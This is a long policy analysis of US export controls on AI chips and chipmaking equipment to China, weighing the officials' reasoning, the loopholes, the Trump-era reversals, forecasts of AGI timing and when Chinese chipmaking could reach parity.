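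Both men are looking back on a bet that went well, so they may remember the theory as tidier than it was. But Buchanan's article predates the policy, and other evidence supports the outline of their account. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the controls to two institutions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and where McGuire led research, recommended export controls in 2021. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports in favour of restricting both chips and chipmaking machines. All of them joined the administration.

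The same history suggests that the policy began with chipmaking equipment. The team had instructions to work on equipment controls before Biden took office, and added AI chips as an extension of that plan. McGuire also calls equipment the foundation. Five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the vast majority of the advanced machines, so a few governments could cut off the supply.

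The first Trump administration had already found the legal tool. In 2019 it barred American companies from supplying the Chinese firm Huawei without a licence, but many of them kept selling from factories abroad. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made anywhere with American technology. This stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei. McGuire says Biden's officials applied the same idea to all of China for certain types of chip.

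Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) announced its aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that, for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Later accounts tend to overstate how much the speech was about AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the phrase to "force multiplier technologies like AI", but Sullivan used it about chips. He listed AI among the force multiplier technologies, alongside microelectronics, biotechnology and clean energy.

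Two weeks later, at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra explained how the administration chose what to restrict. It made no sense, he said, to control something that China could quickly copy or buy from a company in another country. Controls on chipmaking machines made sense if allies cooperated, because the machines take a long time and a lot of money to replicate.

### A policy meant to pay off either way

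McGuire says the officials who doubted the scaling laws supported the controls anyway, because they all thought the return on the policy was positive "no matter what". They didn't need a claim that strong to justify supporting the controls.

Suppose that the controls cost the United States 10 units of value. They bring a benefit of 100 if compute turns out to decide who leads in AI, and 5 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that compute is decisive, the controls are worth imposing on average when

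100p + 5(1 − p) > 10

which is true for any p above about 5%. An official with serious doubts about scaling could therefore support the policy and still expect to lose a little if the doubts proved right. For the controls to pay off in both cases, the 5 would have to be more than 10.

McGuire explains why the policy is good only for the case in which AI chips matter a lot. Buchanan thinks restricting the chips was a good idea regardless of how AI developed, because they are also useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. The controls would probably also cost less if scaling failed, since China would then want fewer of the chips.

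The costs are hard to add up. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Nvidia's total revenue must therefore have grown nearly fivefold. It is hard to argue that the first controls crippled the company, though it would surely have sold more without them. Other costs don't depend on whether scaling works. China responded by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need for many products other than AI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, puts the damage to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. With costs that high, the policy would be hard to justify if compute mattered little. The claim that the policy couldn't lose is therefore doubtful, but the officials had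 a reasonable case for the bet.

They also didn't expect the controls to work immediately. McGuire compares the plan to boiling a frog. A country with few chips can still train a good model while good models need fairly little compute, but it falls behind as each generation needs more. Suppose the best models need four times as much compute every year, and the restricted country starts with exactly enough but can only double its supply each year. It will have half of what it needs after one year and an eighth after three.

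McGuire says this is why the strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 didn't surprise him. His explanation is fair, but it could be used to excuse almost any early failure, so a better test is whether the gap has grown. In January 2025 an American official told the *Financial Times* that US models were six to 18 months ahead. McGuire's interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, put the gap at three to six months in 2026. McGuire said it was hard to know and that Chinese companies themselves complain of a compute shortage. The two estimates are rough and come from different people, but they give no sign of the widening gap that the theory predicted. Smuggling and rented chips may explain part of that.

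### Compute without the transformer

Officials explain the decision in terms of compute, not any particular neural network design. Sullivan's speech doesn't mention the transformer, scaling laws or AGI. McGuire and Buchanan talk about scaling laws, which would justify restricting chips under any architecture they applied to.

The export controls depended indirectly on the transformer. The 2020 paper mainly measured transformers, and GPT-3 is one. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs gained less than transformers from each increase in compute. If LSTMs had still been the leading design in 2020, the curve that impressed Buchanan would probably have been flatter, and the case for restricting chips weaker.

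But a belief in compute and a belief in the transformer can come apart, as the table shows.

| | Compute decides who leads | Compute matters much less |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformers are enough for AGI** | Chip controls protect a lead in today's methods | A rival can reach AGI with the chips it already has |
| **AGI needs a new architecture** | Chip controls protect a lead in exploiting the new design | The lead goes to whoever finds the idea |

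The case for chip controls depends mostly on how much computation AGI will need. Someone who agrees with Sutton that LLMs are the wrong approach, and that methods which use more computation win in the end, has a reason to support the controls. Someone who thinks transformers are enough has a reason to oppose them if they also expect better training to make a few thousand chips sufficient soon. Whether transformers are enough affects when AGI arrives, and so how long the controls would have to last.

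In January 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell distinguished another two beliefs in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. The first is that more compute makes AI more powerful and that building the best models takes the most advanced chips. The second is that AGI is very near and will help its owners build even better AI. If both are true, a lead of a year or two could become permanent. If only the first is true, the lead is still useful but has to be won again with every generation of models. Farrell is very confident that AGI isn't near, and he took DeepSeek's results as a possible sign that the first belief was also too simple.

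### The reasons in the rule and the AGI motive

The government gave different reasons when it published the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its military. Its examples were faster battlefield decisions, autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also accused China of using AI to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. The bureau described AI throughout as a tool for these purposes, and noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

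The rule covers the whole country because, the bureau said, China deliberately removes barriers between its civilian companies and its military, a policy called military-civil fusion, so an American seller often can't tell who will use a product. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* adds that the earlier ban on sales to military users had failed because resellers inside China passed the chips on. Under the new rule, the bureau would refuse most licences for advanced chips, but would consider case by case licences for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by American or allied companies. Americans also needed a licence to help China produce advanced chips, even if they didn't know what the chips were for.

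Triolo thinks the real motive for the controls came from "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware. The idea developed among researchers who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but he argues that by 2022 it had become a plan to stop China from reaching AGI first. He points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, was a major funder of CSET. He also says that the Chinese companies with the best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.

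Some of what the officials later said supports this. McGuire recalls expecting a model that could think as well as a human. In a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, excerpted in a forum post, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Buchanan said that the administration was building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Yet he also told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that everything in the official justification was true. He could have expected AGI and still supported the controls for other reasons.

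Sullivan, who had to win approval for the policy, was less certain about AGI than some of his staff. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that very powerful AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility that governments should plan for, but he didn't regard it as inevitable. He said the original purpose of the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage. Language models later changed his view of which technologies belonged in the "small yard" that the government wanted to protect with a high fence. AGI was probably a strong motive for some of the people who designed the controls, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the government's main motive in 2022.

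The purpose of the controls has also shifted. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan, said that supporters first wanted to deny China certain military applications, then wanted to stop it from building frontier models, and now hope mainly that the United States can run ten times as many AI agents as China. An advantage in the number of agents would affect China's whole economy. Sullivan said that he didn't want to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and that the controls wouldn't do so. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were about economic competition.

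### How the limits missed some chips

Biden approved the controls by early 2022 but asked his staff to keep them narrow. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added to the urgency. That month the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 in China. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, news of the restriction broke on 1 September and drew weeks of criticism before the government released the full policy in October.

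The October rule set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a processing score of 4,800, where the score is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the connection to other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia slowed the connection without reducing the processing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

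| Chip | Processing score | Connection to other chips, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Restricted from April to July 2025 |
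| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Restricted until the decision of December 2025 |

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on connections. A chip now needed a licence if its processing score was high enough, or if it packed enough processing into each square millimetre of silicon. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800. The department also extended the controls to foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. Officials had argued about the new limit for months. One of them told The Wire China that the Commerce Department had wanted to allow a chip about as good as the A800, but the other agencies and the White House refused.

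Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. Its processing score is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster. The faster memory suits it to running models, because a language model reads its weights and its stored keys and values from memory for every new token it writes. Training processes many tokens at once, so it depends more on processing power.

The scaling laws of 2020 described training, and the export limits of 2022 and 2023 mostly restricted what training needs. Once models began to write long chains of thought, the chips that ran them became much more important, and the H20 was well suited to that work. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have acted much earlier on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and would have measured processing per square millimetre from the start. The officials' main idea about compute held up well,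 but they applied it too narrowly.

The equipment controls also had gaps. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. In 2022 the United States chose to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands instead of using the foreign direct product rule to block equipment sales to China from every country. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended its authority over advanced machines made anywhere in the world, but exempted those two allies.

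### The diffusion rule

Chinese companies could still get chips through other countries, so in its last days the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on "AI diffusion". Farrell, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes three groups of countries. Close allies could buy chips with few limits. China and a few others remained cut off. Most countries were in a middle group, each with a national cap on computing power that its companies could exceed by accepting US security and human rights standards. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to export would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of advanced models.

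This was the most ambitious use of the scaling theory, because it was meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia attacked it, as did David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who said it would stop legitimate sales to friendly countries.

The rule no longer restricts anyone in practice, but accounts of how it ended seem to conflict. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the rule. McGuire said in 2026 that the administration had decided not to enforce the rule but hadn't replaced it, so it was technically still on the books. Both accounts can be true, because an agency has to publish a formal notice to remove a regulation, and a press release is not enough.

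The Trump administration also withdrew restrictions, issued late in Biden's term, on renting computing power to Chinese companies. McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. He conceded that this was a large loophole, though the government could at least shut off a rented chip, which it can't do with one already in China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such rentals under export controls.

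### The H20 and H200 decisions

Trump's policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration banned the H20, a step McGuire thinks the Biden administration should already have taken. Triolo says that supporters of compute governance saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint, because AI agents need so much computing power to run. In July the administration reversed the ban, and in August Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By early autumn officials hadn't written that agreement into a regulation, and Nvidia told investors that it might ship some H20s without paying.

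These decisions changed the purpose of the controls. Biden's officials had always told other governments that export controls were about security and were not negotiable. In 2025 the administration restricted chip-design software in response to China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction when China resumed some shipments. It had also closed the White House office that designed the original controls. Several former officials told The Wire China that after this loss of expertise, policy depended largely on the president and a few advisers.

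In December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has 6.7 times the processing score of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department implemented the decision with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule also capped a company's sales of each chip to China at half the volume the company sold in the United States. The government arranged to collect its share as a 25% tariff when the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block sales of weapons.

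Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends the decision. It argues that the objections of former Biden officials depend on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress had plateaued. The first claim doesn't match the officials' own explanations, since Sullivan and Buchanan both defend the controls on the grounds of ordinary military and intelligence advantage. The second looks weaker now because scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply later in 2026.

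Speaking in 2026, McGuire thought the government had approved some H200 exports to China but that none had arrived yet. He expected some to arrive eventually, and estimated that they could add as much computing power in a year as China could produce at home. He also saw little reason to sell them while American AI companies were short of chips. That shortage supports the part of the 2022 theory that the officials were most confident about, because the companies building the best models still want far more compute than they can get.

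## How many years the controls would have to last

The downsides of the bet that officials made in 2022 grow the longer it runs, so supporters need some idea of when the controls can end. The usual method is to compare the date of AGI with the date of chip parity, when China's home-made AI chips match those of the US and its allies. The controls are still working when AGI arrives if it comes before parity, but have stopped mattering if it comes after.

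### The short case and the long case

ICLE framed the choice this way in its 2025 brief and didn't take a side. In its short-timeline case, AI transforms the economy and warfare within two or three years. China might develop or copy these models, but it couldn't run them at scale without advanced chips. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who says training a model achieves almost nothing by itself. The growth and military strength come from using it, which takes a great deal of compute.

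In the long-timeline case, China builds its own chip industry before the important advances arrive. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, says the controls then mainly create competitors in an industry that the United States dominates. He also warns that cutting China off from chips made by TSMC in Taiwan removes a deterrent to war, because as long as China depends on those chips, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would hurt China too. This risk would probably grow the longer the controls lasted.

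Dylan Patel combines the two cases when he says that China will win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". His condition is stricter than AGI arriving before parity. A model that met a definition of AGI in a laboratory wouldn't meet his condition until somebody used it to gain a large economic or military advantage.

### A worked example

Counting from 2026, the controls would have to last two years if AGI arrives in 2028, six if it arrives in 2032, and 24 if it arrives in 2050. They could last nine years if chip parity comes in 2035, but only four if it comes in 2030, and 14 if it comes in 2040. The table shows the number of years from AGI to chip parity, which is negative if parity comes first.

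| AGI arrives | Years of control required | Parity in 2030 | Parity in 2035 | Parity in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 2032 | 6 | −2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2050 | 24 | −20 | −15 | −10 |

The controls last long enough under every assumption about China if AGI arrives in 2028, and under none if it arrives in 2050. The date of parity changes the answer only in the middle row, so someone who expects AGI in the 2030s needs to study Chinese chipmaking closely, but someone who is sure of 2028 or 2050 can ignore it.

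Few people should be sure, so it makes more sense to spread the probability over several dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2032 and 40% in 2050, and gives parity a 10% chance of arriving in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 40% in 2040. If the two dates are independent, the chance that AGI comes first is

0.30 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.57

Raising the chance that China reaches parity in 2030 from 10% to 50% lowers the result to 45%. Moving 20 percentage points from AGI in 2050 to AGI in 2028 raises it to 77%. With these numbers at least, the 20-point change about AGI affects the result more than the 40-point change about China.

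### Who expects AGI in 2028, 2032 or 2050

Published forecasts match all three dates, but the forecasters don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

In April 2026, Greg Brockman expected a system that could do almost any intellectual work on a computer within a couple of years, or by about 2028. Dario Amodei suggested in January 2025, according to ICLE, that extremely powerful AI could emerge in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he still thought it would take another year or two, so his estimate had become later by perhaps a year.

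In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weakly general AI must be a single system that can pass a fairly easy conversation test, solve language puzzles and school mathematics problems, and learn an old video game. Such a system might be useless in most jobs. The first general AI system must also get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and control a robot that assembles a model car. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom ICLE quotes, arrived at 2030 or a little later by taking the dates that AI company leaders gave and adding a few years to account for the leaders' incentives.

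The year 2050 is the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts' median date and probability together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an unconditional forecast would be later. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

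None of these forecasts depends explicitly on the transformer. Someone can believe that transformers are enough and still expect AGI in 2032 or later, because the training might take that long to get right. Someone who doubts the transformer need not expect AGI as late as 2050, either. The rule of thumb in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts the chance of another advance as large as the transformer at 50% by 2035, and researchers would still need time to develop it. That puts AGI in the late 2030s, which is when the date of parity matters most.

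Public debate often overlooks these differences. In *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, an article from the investment firm Contrary, Sehgal and Harrison (2025) contrast Brockman, who called 2025 the "year of agents", with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spoke of a "decade of agents". They infer that Brockman expects transformative AI within five years and that Karpathy expects it to take at least ten, and they draw opposite conclusions about the controls from the two timelines. But a remark about when agents will become useful isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

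### When China could make its own lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on silicon. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines send the light through water to sharpen the pattern. They can make 7-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean denser circuits) by printing a layer of the chip in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print finer features in fewer passes. China has never received one, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore makes its best chips on imported DUV machines, while TSMC is producing 2-nanometre chips with EUV.

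The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) estimates when China could replace the imports. It forecasts when China's machines will be in large-scale commercial use, because a prototype that prints a few chips can come many years earlier. It uses two methods. The first starts from the year when China began and adds the time the world's chip industry took to develop the technology. The second finds the ASML machine most similar to China's latest prototype and assumes that China will need as long as ASML did to get from there to commercial production.

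| Milestone | Method | Time it took elsewhere | China's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm | Whole industry, early | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV for 7 nm | Whole industry, late | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm | Matching machine, early | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV for 7 nm | Matching machine, late | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
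| EUV for 5 nm | Whole industry, early | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Whole industry, late | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Matching machine, early | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Matching machine, late | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

These figures are only a starting point for a forecast, as the AI Futures Project says, because ASML is almost the only example. China might be faster because it knows what worked. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on droplets of tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. China also has former ASML employees, parts from old ASML machines, stolen secrets and a $48 billion state investment fund.

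But ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, while Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines because imported ones are faster and waste less silicon. ASML could also rely on suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers. A delay in any one component would delay the whole machine.

Some forecasts sound much earlier, such as Dylan Patel's in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines could be described as pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so a pre-commercial machine in 2030 could lead to commercial production in the early 2030s or in the 2040s.

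News from 2026 doesn't change this picture much. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun to produce its own immersion machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives the target as five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At five a year, China would need 26 years to make as many machines as ASML makes in one.

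In October the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, one component of a lithography machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a claimed output of just over 15 watts and compares it with early Western light sources, which delivered about 10 watts in 2007 and 11 watts in 2012. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, eight to thirteen years after those sources. The same interval from 2026 would put commercial production in China between 2034 and 2039. That estimate may be too early, because Langdao seems to measure its light at the source, before the losses that ASML's figures include.

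The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays an article from The Korea Herald, reports that a commercial system needs roughly 500 watts and that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. It also describes a separate state project in Shenzhen, where engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but hasn't made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

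### Memory, yields and Huawei's output

The lack of lithography machines limits how good China's chips can be. For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many it can make more than the lack of lithography machines does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

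Much of China's chip production still depends on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory.

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much memory but gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times as large. As Chinese memory factories expand, Huawei's weaker processors account for more of the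 gap.

That weakness starts with SMIC, whose best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation. SMIC also wastes more silicon. In a simple model, the share of chips without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a piece of silicon of 6.65 square centimetres is usable 26% of the time, and one of 4 square centimetres 45% of the time. Those are roughly the sizes of the processors in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* adds an estimate from JP Morgan that SMIC's silicon takes about eight months to become a finished Huawei chip. TSMC needs around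 three for similar work, so its engineers can see the results of a change much sooner.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are about as low. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, who helped design the controls, made deliberately generous assumptions about the number of chips. Feith's piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, relies on figures from the Institute for Progress. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counts only Huawei's newest chips.

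| Estimate | Year | Huawei's computing power | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2025 | 5% | Nvidia |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | 4% | Nvidia |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2027 | 2% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | Under 4% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only | 2028 | About 1% | Nvidia |
| Feith | 2026 | 1–2% | All US production |
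| Perry World House | 2026 | Under 1% | Huawei's US competitors |

The agreement is reassuring, but several of these people want to keep the controls, and other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI chips. The comparison also depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory at 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 when measured by how fast the chips can read their memory. Huawei also connects its chips into very large systems to make up for their individual weakness, although its software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

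Some analysts are more optimistic about China. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, describes Chinese high-bandwidth memory as "one cycle, not one decade" behind. That may be right about the technology, but China would also have to match production volume to reach parity. Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China expands its production of this memory eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, but Nvidia would still make about seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

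Parity in 2030 therefore looks very unlikely. When it would come after that depends on growth rates that nobody knows. Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of 15 million H100s in 2030, and Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year from 100 million in 2028. Nvidia's output in 2030 would then be 15 times Huawei's. If Huawei's output doubled every year after that, it would catch up in about nine years, around 2039. If it tripled every year, it would catch up in about four. Parity in 2035 would need growth close to the faster rate, and China would probably have to achieve that before it had EUV machines in commercial use. A date around 2040 seems more likely than 2035, though AI that speeds up engineering could bring it forward.

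### How long a control takes to work

A new restriction also takes time to affect AI models. David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in 2025 that the fight over chip production was therefore mostly pointless. If AGI comes soon, he wrote, new factories will open too late to matter, and if it comes late, countries will gain more from using AI widely than from controlling where companies make the chips.

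Erich Grunewald, who studies chip policy, replied that Manheim had mixed up controls with very different delays. A company needs about six to twelve months to buy and install AI chips, and another six to eighteen months to develop a model with them. A chip ban therefore begins to affect new models after one to two years, and the running of existing models sooner. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. EUV machines have been blocked since 2019, and Grunewald thinks the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. He estimated that equipment controls imposed in 2025 would affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models around 2030. The delay for controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software would be between those for chips and equipment.

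Manheim accepted these estimates but thought they partly supported him. He was right that an equipment control that starts to work in 2030 is useless if AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030. By the same estimates, a chip control imposed in 2026 would affect models by 2027 or 2028, just in time for 2028, the earliest AGI date in the worked example. A new equipment control would not affect models until about 2031, which is too late for AGI in 2028 and only a year before AGI in 2032. The equipment controls already in place, however, are limiting China's supply now.

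Grunewald also thought that present controls could affect China's access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. Another participant in the discussion, who works on chip export policy, objected to dividing the future into short and long timelines. He thought China could catch up substantially after 2035 but probably not before, which leaves about a decade in which the controls could matter a great deal. Manheim later moved substantially towards the view that it matters who owns the chips, partly because the big AI developers can't easily rent what they need.

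### Whether the effect grows with time

McGuire's image of boiling a frog implies that later years of control do more than earlier ones, whereas the comparison of dates treats every year as equally useful. His estimates for Huawei fit his image, since its output relative to Nvidia's falls from 5% to 2% in two years even though he assumed that it would make five times as many chips.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts America's existing stock of computing power at ten times China's. It cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If additions continued at that ratio, America's overall lead would gradually rise from ten times towards 31. But smuggling at the usual rate would reduce the ratio of additions to about ten,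 and allowing direct sales of advanced chips could reduce it to about two. A leaky control that lasts ten years might therefore achieve less than a strict one that lasts three.

In the early years, the controls showed little sign of a growing effect on Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concludes that equipment controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking significantly, while chip controls had hardly slowed Chinese models. The signs of a chip shortage were clearest in running models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after it released a popular model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet media reports at the time suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, often in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned firms. If so, China wasn't simply short of chips, though the idle ones may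 have been in the wrong places or too poorly connected for large models.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the controls' effect on supply will grow for a while and then weaken. Huawei's share drops when the foreign memory runs out, reaches its lowest point around 2027 or 2028, and could recover as Chinese memory factories expand. If so, AGI in 2028 would arrive when the controls were near their strongest. If AGI arrived in 2032 instead, the controls might have three years left before parity in 2035, but they might be weakening throughout that time.

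### Whether the controls bring parity closer

The controls may also bring forward the date when China can make competitive chips itself. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, and those sales fund better ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* relays a report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* credits the controls with helping Huawei become a prominent supplier. In September, Huawei moved the planned launch of its next major chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

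According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have had record sales as factories replaced foreign suppliers. SMIC can't get the ASML machines it needs to expand its most advanced production, so it now has a reason to help a domestic maker of lithography machines.

But China was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before 2022. It founded its first lithography company, SMEE, in 2002 and made EUV machines a national goal in 2015. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that selling China chips wouldn't end this effort, because self-sufficiency is a political aim and the state can keep funding it even when imports are cheaper. The EUV controls have almost certainly delayed parity overall. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more and might now be second only to TSMC in advanced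 chips.

The claim that controls hasten parity is therefore stronger for chip controls than for equipment controls. Even if chip controls do hasten parity, that changes whether parity or AGI comes first only for some AGI dates. Suppose China would reach parity in 2040 if it could buy American chips, and in 2035 if it couldn't. The five-year difference wouldn't change the order if AGI arrived in 2028 or 2032, before both dates, or in 2050, after both. If AGI arrived in 2037, China would already have reached parity with the controls in place, but not without them.

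### What happens after AGI arrives

If the United States builds AGI in 2028 and China reaches parity in 2035, the United States would probably have AGI to itself for less than those seven years, because China could build AGI before reaching parity. It would need only enough chips for one large training run, or a copy of somebody else's model. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, China would have AGI by 2029 or 2030, and both countries would have it for the five or six years before parity.

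During those years the controls would mainly limit how much AI China could run, and Lambert told an interviewer that this was a large part of their purpose. The shortage of chips could be severe. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

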